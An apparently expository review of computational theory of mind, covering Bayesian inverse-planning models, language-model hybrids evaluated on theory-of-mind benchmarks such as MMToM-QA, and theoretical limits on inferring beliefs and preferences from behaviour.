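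The full model's ratings differed most clearly from people's on statements about knowledge. In one maze, the player walks confidently past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3. Participants tended to agree that he didn't know which box held the red key, because he hadn't looked. The model gave that statement a probability below 50%, because it treats any true belief as knowledge and he may well have been right. For sentences about what the player initially knew, the model's correlation with people's ratings was only 0.31, even when the researchers supplied correct translations. A probability distribution represents how confident the player is but not how he became confident, and people seem to care about how he became confident when they say that someone "knows" something.

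### When the player already knows

The first version of the model, in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, avoided most of these difficulties by assuming that the player knows what is in every box and the observer does not. "The player believes there is a red key in box 1" is then true exactly when there is one, and the observer learns about the player's beliefs by working out where the keys are. For example, if a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, the observer can infer that there is no blue key in it.

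In a test with 100 participants and 18 mazes, this version's inferences correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of belief sentences and at 0.93 with their judgments of the player's goal. A model observer that ignored the need for keys correlated at most 0.19 with the belief ratings. Although the player in this version can never be mistaken or unsure, the two unknowns still depend on each other, because what walking past a box implies about its contents depends on which gem the player wants.

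The true-belief observer in the later study is this same model, but its correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.10 when players search, hesitate and open empty boxes. The mazes and sentences also changed between the studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the first result doesn't show how poorly the model performs when its true-belief assumption is wrong.

### Crumbs on the floor

An observer may also arrive after the agent has gone. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of an empty receptionist's desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone. The receptionist was probably restless and not very busy, and the phone suggests she believed she would be back soon.

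Their own model deals with a simpler case. Someone has walked through a room from one of up to three doors to one of three corners, and has dropped some cookie crumbs on the way. The observer sees only the room and the crumbs, and has to infer the door *d* and the goal *g*. The likelihood of the scene *s* is a sum over every path *t* that the visitor could have taken:

P(s | d, g) = Σₜ P(s | t) · P(t | d, g)

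The first factor is the probability that a visitor who took a given path would leave the crumbs where they were found. Lopez-Brau and colleagues assume that the visitor is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the path, so this factor is 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor comes from ordinary planning, with short paths more probable than long ones. Suppose the visitor was heading for corner C, and the only sensible path there is 5 squares long from one door and 10 from another. If both paths cross the crumbs, the likelihoods are 1/5 and 1/10, so the nearer door is twice as probable.

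Forty participants judged 23 such rooms, and the model's predictions correlated with their average answers at 0.94. The researchers had fixed the model's parameters and registered its predictions in advance. For goals, they also tested a regression based on distances between the crumbs, corners and doors, which achieved a correlation of only 0.49. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because they fitted the regression to the top-rated corner in each room rather than to the full spread of answers. They also told participants that visitors went directly to a corner and used each door equally often, which are two of the model's main assumptions.

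In a second experiment, 160 people also saw which doors or corners the same visitor had used on nine earlier occasions. The model used these habits to set its prior, and the correlation was 0.91.

The researchers also tested whether people reach these answers by imagining the visitor's path. They asked 40 other people to draw the path they thought the visitor had taken in each of the original 23 rooms. Each person could draw only one path per room, but the proportions of drawings that started at each door and ended at each corner correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgments. People drew more roundabout paths than the model did. In a final experiment, participants could judge from the positions of two piles of crumbs whether one or two people had been in the room.

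None of this tests inferences about beliefs. The visitor knows the layout of the room, has a fixed goal and never searches for anything. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, an early conference abstract (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger), presents the model as an account of how people infer mental states, but the only mental state in the published model is the goal. Adding beliefs would be mathematically simple. The planning term would become P(t | b, g), where *b* is what the visitor believed, and the observer would infer *b* along with the rest. Some evidence suggests that people can do this. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite work by Pelz and others in which preschoolers inferred what someone had known from the traces left by that person's search.

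### The student's lunch, with other evidence

The food-truck example lets us compare a facial expression with an action as evidence. When the student had walked around the building and seen the Lebanese truck, but had not yet moved again, the observer gave a probability of 0.49 each to Mexican and Lebanese food being his favourite. Suppose he then looks disappointed, and that people look disappointed 90% of the time when their favourite is missing, 10% of the time when they have found it, and half the time when they preferred the Korean truck all along. The probability that Mexican is his favourite rises to 0.88, and the probability that he had expected to find it rises to 0.86. Seeing him turn back instead had raised these probabilities to 0.96 and 0.94.

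The observer would learn more from his face if the Korean truck had driven away in the meantime. He would then have to eat Lebanese food or go hungry, so his next move would reveal little about which truck he had hoped for, but he could still look disappointed. If the far spot had been empty, his face would not help the observer tell whether he had wanted Mexican or Lebanese food, because he would be disappointed either way.

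A remark from the student could settle that case. If he had said on setting out that he expected to find the Mexican truck, and the observer believed him, then seeing him walk around the building would lead the observer to assign a probability of 0.94 to Mexican being his favourite, whatever he found there. The observer would already know his belief from the remark, so could infer his desire from the effort of the walk.

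The observer would learn least from physical traces. A dropped napkin behind the building and an empty box from the Korean truck fit a student who searched for something better and came back as well as one who bought Korean food first and then went for a walk. The inference about the missing Mexican truck depends on the order of events, which the observer cannot tell from the napkin and the box.

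## Joint inference in open-ended scenes with language models

Baker and colleagues could list everything the hungry student might want or believe, because the campus had only three trucks and two parking spots. Nobody can make such a list for a conversation, which could be about anything, or for an ordinary kitchen. If ten objects could each be in any of twelve cupboards and appliances, a belief would have to cover about 62 billion arrangements.

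Researchers have tried to work around this by reducing the planning needed for each hypothesis, using language models to supply hypotheses and probabilities, and having language models write a model for each scene.

### Looking for a cupcake

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *MMToM-QA*, a test of 600 questions about people looking for things at home. For each question, a program receives a video from a household simulator and a text describing the rooms and the person's actions, and has to choose the more likely of two statements.

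In one video, Emily walks into the kitchen, passes a wine glass on a table, opens and closes the sixth cabinet, and heads for the fourth. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass.

The answer is a cupcake, because she walked past the glass. But an observer that assumes her beliefs are true could not explain why she searched the cabinets instead of going straight to the microwave.

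Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone looking for a cupcake would walk past the glass with probability 0.9, then open the sixth cabinet with probability 0.1, then head for the fourth with probability 0.1. For someone who wants a glass and has just seen one, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.02. The odds are then 9 × 5 × 5, or 225 to one, in favour of the cupcake.

A different kind of question would state that Emily wants a cupcake and ask whether she thinks there is one in the fourth cabinet. There isn't one, but she is much more likely to go there if she thinks there might be, so the right answer is yes.

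Many of the questions that Jin and colleagues describe as joint inference leave only one thing to infer. The 300 belief questions state the person's goal, and 75 of the 300 goal questions state a belief. The other 225 goal questions are closer to the food-truck problem, because the program has to infer what the person wants without being given her beliefs.

### Planning only as far as needed

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that agents plan a little at a time. The observer can then do the same, which reduces the computation needed to plan for every hypothesis.

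In their model, the agent searches for a plan until it has considered a limited number of states. It carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also imperfect. The agent chooses which state *s* to explore next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where f(s) is the cost of reaching *s* plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost of reaching the goal, and γ sets how erratic the search is.

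The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS):

1. It draws a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal and an empty plan, and gives them equal weight.
2. When the agent moves, it extends each hypothesis by one step. It does more planning only if the hypothesised plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what it has just observed.
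4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops the light ones and copies the heavy ones.
5. It then varies the copies, either by trying goals close to the agent's current position or by replanning from around the point where the hypothesised path left the real one. A goal it dropped earlier can return this way.

The total weight on each goal approximates its posterior probability.

In one example, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys first, and can then no longer reach it. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the blue gem as the goal, but SIPS infers it correctly. Bad planning can therefore mislead an observer about an agent's desires, much as a false belief can.

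Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that SIPS was more accurate than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, often with orders of magnitude less computation. They did not compare it with language models. SIPS infers goals and plans but not beliefs, although the model of belief sentences in the gem-and-key mazes uses a variant that includes beliefs. SIPS needs a list of possible goals and a formal description of the environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes.

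*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the need for a fixed list of goals. In one task, an agent spells words by stacking lettered blocks. When the agent puts I on top of N, the program proposes "pink" as a possible goal, then uses inverse planning to test it against later moves.

### Language models inside Bayes' rule

For MMToM-QA, Jin and colleagues developed a method called BIP-ALM. It uses GPT-4 to translate the text into statements such as "the cupcake is in the microwave", and a vision program to extract similar statements from the video. It combines the two and turns the answer options into hypotheses, each pairing a goal *g* with a current belief *b*. Each hypothesis gets a score:

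score(g, b) = P(b | what the person has seen) · Πₜ P(aₜ | g, bₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step *t*, and bₜ is an estimate of her belief at that step. The method assumes that she initially thinks an object is equally likely to be anywhere, and it rules out places as she looks in them.

Computing the last factor would normally require a planner. BIP-ALM instead gives a small language model the scene, the goal and the possible locations of the object, and uses the probability the model assigns to the person's next action, so the model doesn't have to answer the question itself.

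People scored 93.0% on the test, BIP-ALM 76.7%, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, 44.0%. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. When the person was about to open a container that held what she wanted, GPT-4V identified her belief correctly 94% of the time. When the container didn't hold it, GPT-4V was right only 13% of the time, because it answered as if she knew what was inside. BIP-ALM scored 68% on those questions. On goal questions where someone opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V scored only 4% and BIP-ALM 72%. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V always treated one of the objects inside as the goal.

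BIP-ALM had an advantage because Jin and colleagues trained its language model on 1,000 other videos that they generated in the same way. But they report that the method beat GPT-4 alone even without this training, and that it generalized to 120 questions about simulated people controlled by three volunteers.

The method was still designed for one person looking for one object. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, tried to automate the choice of model as well. AutoToM uses a language model to put the observed states, actions and remarks in order, and to propose the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question. The language model suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the conditional probabilities, such as the chance of an action given a belief and a goal. The program discards implausible values and applies Bayes' rule. It then calculates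 the usefulness of the model:

U = −H − α · n

The entropy H measures uncertainty about the answer, *n* is the number of mental variables, and α sets the penalty for each variable. If U is too low, the program adds a variable or includes an earlier moment in the story.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She then starts to arrange them in a bouquet, and the question is whether she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM's first model leaves out her action and gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks so. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so U is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her action and her goal to the model. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so Kavya probably thinks they are fresh.

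This rule rewards confidence, whether or not the inference is accurate. When the student set off around the building, the true-belief observer assigned a 96% probability to his wanting Lebanese food. A program that stopped there because the probability was high would never infer what he believed.

On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 75.5%, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, scored 44.0% on its own. AutoToM was also more flexible than BIP-ALM. On *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a test involving several people, AutoToM scored 81.4%, compared with 63.6% for GPT-4o alone and 33.9% for BIP-ALM.

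Observers also need to know what else someone could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list these alternatives. Two people who bite into the same burrito, for example, could have fetched a knife or gone without. The language model rates each option for how well it satisfies their desire, how much effort it takes and how much interpersonal risk it involves. An inverse-planning model then infers how much they wanted the food or how close they are. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, this model captured people's inferences about desires, physical surroundings and relationships. It does not infer beliefs, because it treats the pair as one agent with shared knowledge.

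*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a robot that builds a block structure with a person. Each knows only what the structure should look like from their own side. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible target structure and compares the predictions with what the person did. With this inference, the pair needed fewer steps than with the same language-model planner alone, and people trusted the robot more. But this was a pilot study with only five participants.

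### What newer scores measure

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer language models on MMToM-QA and presents PDDL-MIND, a system that does no inverse planning. A language model translates the starting situation and the story's actions into PDDL. An ordinary program then carries out the actions one by one, ignores any that are impossible, and records the state after each step. The language model answers the question from this record.

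The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four rows come from Jin and colleagues, the fifth from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Yi and colleagues.

| | Belief questions | Goal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with video and text | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| People, with text only | 91.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4V alone | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.0 |
| BIP-ALM | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
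| AutoToM with GPT-4o | – | – | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 85.3 | 43.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.3 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with PDDL-MIND | 92.7 | 89.0 | 90.9 |

Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4o alone scored 44.0 in Zhang and colleagues' test but 61.4 when Yi and colleagues had it reason step by step. Yi and colleagues also list AutoToM at 83.0, probably from a later version, and BIP-ALM at only 56.2. Their overall scores for the language models alone seem to weight the seven question types equally, although some types have more questions than others. If every question counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone would score 72.4.

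Claude Sonnet 4.5 does well on belief questions on its own but is near chance on goal questions, and nearly all of the improvement from PDDL-MIND is on goal questions. The belief questions state what the person wants, while most of the goal questions don't state what she believes. The language models do worst when neither her beliefs nor her desires are given. This may be why their results look like the reverse of children's development, in which an understanding of desires seems to come first.

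Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests mostly measure how well a model can parse a story and keep track of the world, and that reasoning about beliefs is a much smaller problem. PDDL-MIND's scores support this, but its record also includes which objects each person has seen. In Baker and colleagues' model, working out what someone can see is part of theory of mind, so PDDL-MIND does some of the theory-of-mind reasoning for the language model.

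Most of the remaining errors are also reasoning errors. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave with PDDL-MIND on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, and found that the record was correct in 27. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and GPT-4o concludes that she was looking for chips.

### Letting a language model write the model

PDDL-MIND uses hand-written rules that cover seven actions, such as opening, grabbing and telling. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, where a language model retrieves relevant background knowledge and writes a small probabilistic program for the situation. Bayesian inference in that program then gives the answer. The paper also proposes this as a hypothesis about how people reason. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023)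 had already used a similar method to infer goals, translating a verbal description of a scene into PDDL and then applying inverse planning.

A language model that writes the rules can get them wrong. When Yi and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own PDDL rules, its score on MMToM-QA fell from 88.3 to 74.9. That is still well above the 61.4 it scored alone, so even imperfect rules seem to help.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a theory of mind is a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for a single kind of task, as SQL is for searching databases. The paper's example is memo, a language for modelling how people reason about each other, with terms such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". The food-truck model and a model of Emily's search would each be a program in such a language.

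They give three reasons for preferring a language to a single probabilistic model. A Bayesian network has a fixed number of variables, but people can reason about any number of agents and about what Alice knows that Bob wants. The food-truck model also contains facts about walls, which are not part of a theory of mind, whereas a language can leave these out and draw on them when needed. Finally, researchers could represent different theories of mind as different languages. A three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs would have a language that cannot express them. Goodman and colleagues compared a copy theorist and a perspective theorist on a single task, but two languages would make different predictions about every situation that both can describe.

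Chandra and colleagues argue for this mainly through worked examples. Several laboratories already use memo to build models, which shows that it is practical for cognitive scientists, but not that people think in it.

### Networks that learn from behaviour

A neural network can also learn to predict agents' actions without anyone specifying how beliefs and desires cause them. Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced such a network, ToMnet, in 2018. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how ToMnet learns from many agents moving around small grids, then adapts its predictions to a new agent after a few observations. In ToMnet's version of the false-belief task, the agent prefers a blue object but has to go somewhere else first. The experimenters move the object in the meantime, and the network has to predict where the agent will look for it.

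A network could get this right without representing beliefs separately from desires, for example by learning only that agents return to where their favourite object used to be. Mao and colleagues also report Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn this way.

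Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*) built a network that estimates beliefs and preferences separately. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, and may wrongly believe that some are closed. One part of the network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. Another compares those walks with five recent ones to estimate which places he thinks are open. The part that predicts his destination receives only these two estimates and his current path, so the researchers can change an estimated belief or preference and see how the prediction changes.

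Replacing a pedestrian's preferences shifted the predicted destinations to suitable places. Marking a place as closed in his beliefs lowered the predicted probability that he would go there, though not in a simple way. The network predicted destinations about as well as a similar one without the restriction, so the separation doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much.

The network learned to separate beliefs from desires because the simulator supplied the correct values of both during training. Data about real people have no such labels. The simulated pedestrians' tastes also never change, so if one stops visiting a café, the network can infer that the pedestrian believes the café has closed, whereas a real person may have tired of it.

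### Explicit structure or larger models

In 2023, Kosinski reported that language models passed classic false-belief tests without being trained specifically for them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describe the dispute that followed. Critics suspected that the tests had appeared in the training data, and Ullman found that small changes to the tests could make the models fail.

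In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Some models answered that she believed the label even when a friend she trusts had told her the bag contained popcorn. In another version, the bag is transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later research from 2025 in which spelling out what such details imply corrected many of the errors. This suggests that the models often lacked knowledge about the situation rather than the ability to reason about beliefs.

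Standard Bayesian models would also need an addition to handle the trusted friend. Gurney and Marsella (2026) point out in *The Theory of Mind Utility* that these models explain false beliefs by what the agent could see, and don't represent who told her what or how credible that person was.

Larger models have made explicit structure unnecessary for some tests. On BigToM, a set of short stories like Kavya's, Gemini 2.0 Pro alone scored 86.3% and AutoToM scored 86.9%. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, scores for language models alone have risen from 55.3% with GPT-4V to 93.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models can also improve the structured methods, which get many of their probabilities from language models. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from using language models with up to 405 billion parameters inside a Bayesian planner.

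Whatever AutoToM's scores, its explicit structure lets a researcher examine a wrong answer and check whether AutoToM left out a belief or misjudged the probability of an action. The structure ensures that the program combines the probabilities correctly, but the language model's estimates can still be wrong.

The best evidence that explicit structure improves accuracy comes from the goal questions, where PDDL-MIND raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 51.5% to 89.0%. That model is already a year old, and a newer one might answer these questions well without help. PDDL-MIND also achieved this gain by recording the state of the world and what people had seen, so the gain is not evidence that a program needs explicit inverse planning.

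## Why actions alone do not fix both beliefs and desires

Different combinations of belief and desire sometimes lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no observer can tell them apart by watching. This limit applies even though some programs can now answer most questions about what a person wants without being told what she believes.

### Two people and a box

Suppose opening a box takes an effort of 2, and the box may contain a prize. One person is 90% sure the prize is there and values it at 4. Another thinks there is a 40% chance and values it at 9. The expected value of the contents is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the first person and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for the second, so opening the box has an expected utility of 1.6 for both. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, each opens it with probability 0.83.

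An observer who watched them face this choice a thousand times, without ever learning what was inside, could estimate that 0.83 very well. An observer who also knew β could calculate that belief times value is 3.6. But a belief of 0.6 and a value of 6 would fit just as well, as would any other pair with the same product. Likewise, the mistaken Harold and the desperate Harold fit the observed actions equally well.

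A different choice can distinguish the two people. If the prize is in plain sight but takes an effort of 6 to reach, beliefs about the box no longer matter. The first person would lose 2 by taking the prize, so would never prefer to, while the second would gain 3. The table shows this test and two others.

| Option | Expected gain, first person | Expected gain, second person |
|---|---|---|
| Open the box at an effort of 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
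| Take the prize in plain sight at an effort of 6 | −2 | 3 |
| Open the box at an effort of 4.5, after it rattles | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Swap the box for a lottery with a 60% chance of the prize | −1.2 | 1.8 |

The rattle is a new observation. If it is twice as likely when the prize is inside as when it is not, Bayes' rule raises the first person's belief from 0.90 to 0.95 and the second's from 0.40 to 0.57. The second person was less certain, so her belief rises more, and she is now willing to make a greater effort.

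The lottery offers a known 60% chance of winning the same prize as the box, so how much someone values the prize doesn't affect which of the two is better. The choice depends only on whether they think the chance of finding the prize in the box is above or below 60%.

An observer could also learn what a person believes by asking how likely they think something is, provided they answer honestly. Sometimes a second action shows which combination of belief and desire explains the behavior, without the observer intervening, as when the hungry student turned back from the Lebanese truck.

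### Measuring beliefs and utilities from choices

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure both beliefs and utilities from a person's choices. His essay *Truth and Probability* describes a method with three steps:

1. Find an event that she considers as likely as not and doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose she prefers dinner to a snack. If she doesn't mind whether she gets dinner on heads and a snack on tails or the other way round, she gives heads a probability of 0.5.
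2. Use the coin to measure utilities. Set the prize at 1 and nothing at 0. If she is indifferent between dinner for certain and a coin toss for the prize, dinner is worth 0.5 to her. Further tosses between outcomes already on the scale fill in the rest.
3. Use the utilities to measure beliefs. If she is indifferent between dinner for certain and whatever is in the box, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it contains the prize.

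More generally, suppose she is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble that gives her A if some event happens and B if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in the event is then

b = (U(C) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B))

The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale are arbitrary, like the numbers on a thermometer. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves b unchanged. Her choices can therefore determine her utilities only up to scale and origin, but that is enough to predict what she will do.

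The statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered a person's preferences among acts, where an act is anything that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and set out postulates for consistent preferences. Under one of them, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the person's preference between the acts must not depend on what that outcome is. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution and a utility function fixed up to scale and origin.

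This is a strong result, but it requires far more choices than anyone makes. The person must have a preference between any two acts, including acts that nobody could offer her, and her preferences must be perfectly consistent. An observer who watches someone for an afternoon sees only a few choices, and some of those are careless.

### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

Savage's result also depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, even a complete set of choices doesn't determine a person's beliefs.

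A football fan may be equally happy to bet on his team winning or losing. One explanation is that he thinks each result has a 50% chance, and that winning £10 has a utility of 10 for him in either case. Each bet is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Another explanation is that he is 80% sure his team will win, but the money means more to him after a defeat, when he needs cheering up. If his utilities are 0.625 times as large when the team wins and 2.5 times as large when it loses, a bet on a win is worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and a bet on a loss is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5, the same as under the first explanation.

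The same thing happens with every other choice, because expected utility depends only on the product of belief and utility in each state, and 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal the original 0.5. An observer can replace the fan's beliefs b with any other beliefs b′ that rule out nothing he considers possible, and make up for it by changing his utilities:

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) · b(s) / b′(s)

Bets at known odds no longer help. A lottery ticket with a 60% chance of £10, whatever happens in the match, is worth 6 to the fan under either explanation. Giving the fan new information hardly helps either. If he hears that the star player is injured, Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of beliefs by the same factors, so his bets still rank the same under both. The strength of his preferences can differ, but an observer could use this only if sure that β had stayed the same. Otherwise, the observer has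 to ask him what he thinks.

£10 matters four times as much to the fan after a defeat as after a win. Checking his choices against Savage's postulates can't reveal this, because they require only that he prefer more money to less whether his team wins or loses, and he does.

In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann gave a more serious example, in which a man's wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet on her survival to the same bet on a coin toss, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because the money would mean little to him if she died.

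The food-truck model avoids this problem by assuming that a Mexican lunch is worth the same to the student no matter where the trucks are parked. That assumption is reasonable for lunch but would be a poor one for medicine, which is worth more to someone who is ill. An observer who saw a man buy medicine couldn't tell from that alone whether he was fairly sure he was ill or thought it unlikely but dreaded the illness.

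### When the planning process is also unknown

Up to this point, the observer has known how people turn beliefs and desires into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A planner is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. It includes her false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases as well as her reasoning. Her behaviour is a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. Suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, so that further watching would add nothing.
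2. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. It can simply ignore the reward function and output the policy. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.
3. Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity.
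4. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are together enough to reproduce the policy. So the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple, because a few lines of code are enough to build them from the policy.
6. Any pair also has an opposite, which reverses the reward function and has a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.
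7. Simplicity therefore doesn't pick out the right pair.

The absurd pairs in step 5 give three accounts of Harold's walk to the library. In the first, he wants nothing and walks there anyway. In the second, he wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he is doing. In the third, he hates everything he does and always chooses the worst option. Step 6 adds a fourth account, in which he wants to avoid getting the book but plans so perversely that he walks towards it.

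An absurd pair can be built from whatever program predicts Harold best, even one that represents his beliefs and desires in detail. The pair just adds a few lines that relabel the program's result, so it makes the same predictions about what Harold will do next. A list of his past actions could not do this.

One weakness of the argument is that complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

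They also conjecture, going beyond step 7, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to specify how biased people are. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, which an absurd pair doesn't need to do because it never separates mistakes from desires. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair in step 6 shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone's desires from their opposites.

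A helper who misjudges a person's beliefs and desires could do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

### What supports the assumptions people make

People infer each other's desires every day, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer desires.

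The softmax rule is one such assumption. It rules out the perverse Harold, but justifying it is harder.

Successful prediction can't justify it, since the perverse Harold behaves exactly like the ordinary one. Agreement with human judgments can't justify it either. The food-truck model closely matched people's ratings of the student's desires, but the student was a cartoon and had no real desires. The match is evidence that people make assumptions like the model's, whether or not those assumptions are true.

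Evidence other than actions could help separate beliefs from desires. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who knows only the policy, but psychologists also study perception, memory and the brain. If Harold has never seen a notice of the library's opening hours, we have reason to think he doesn't know them, whatever he does next. Such evidence supports assumptions about beliefs better than assumptions about desires.

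People have some knowledge of their own minds and can report what they want, but a report is another action. An observer who takes Harold at his word assumes that he is trying to tell the truth. The same words would also fit a Harold who wanted the opposite and always said the opposite of what he meant. The same problem arises when people compare two answers from a language model to help train it.

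The hardest assumptions to justify are those about what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone pays more for wine in a beautiful bottle. She may want the beautiful bottle, or she may mistakenly expect it to contain better wine. Asking her might help, but people disagree about such questions and change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about whether it was rational to violate one of Savage's postulates, and some reversed their answers after hearing an argument. They also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

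Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems right for assumptions that are partly about value, such as whether to respect a desire that the buyer would give up after an argument, but not for assumptions about fact, such as whether she expected better wine.

### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Even when an observer's assumptions are well supported, behaviour may narrow down the reward function without fixing it, in which case the reward function is called partially identifiable. Some of the assumptions will also be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out the consequences of both problems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

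They start with an observer whose model is exactly right. If an agent follows the softmax rule, its behaviour fixes its reward function except for two kinds of change. The first is called potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the state before the action *a*, *s*′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out over time.

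The second kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. In the box example, suppose the chance of finding the prize really is 90%. Someone who values the prize at 4 and an empty box at 0 gets 3.6 on average from opening it, as does someone who values the prize at 3 and an empty box at 9.

Neither change affects how plans rank in the environment where the observer learned the reward function, so the remaining ambiguity does not matter to an observer who only needs to rank plans there. An agent who always makes the best choice reveals less about her preferences than a softmax agent does. If she always picks the first of three options, the observer never learns which she would put second, but a softmax agent's occasional slips would show it.

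The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If the chance of finding the prize drops to 10%, opening the box is worth 0.4 to the first person and 8.4 to the second. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned under one set of transition probabilities is not guaranteed to lead to good plans under another. The same is true when the discount rate changes, as long as actions have some effect on what happens.

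The observer's model of the agent may also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets a strict standard for this case, requiring the inferred reward function to rank all plans correctly or, more leniently, to identify the best ones. If the agent is softmax, an observer who assumes the wrong β still meets the stricter requirement, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. No other error in the softmax model meets the stricter requirement.

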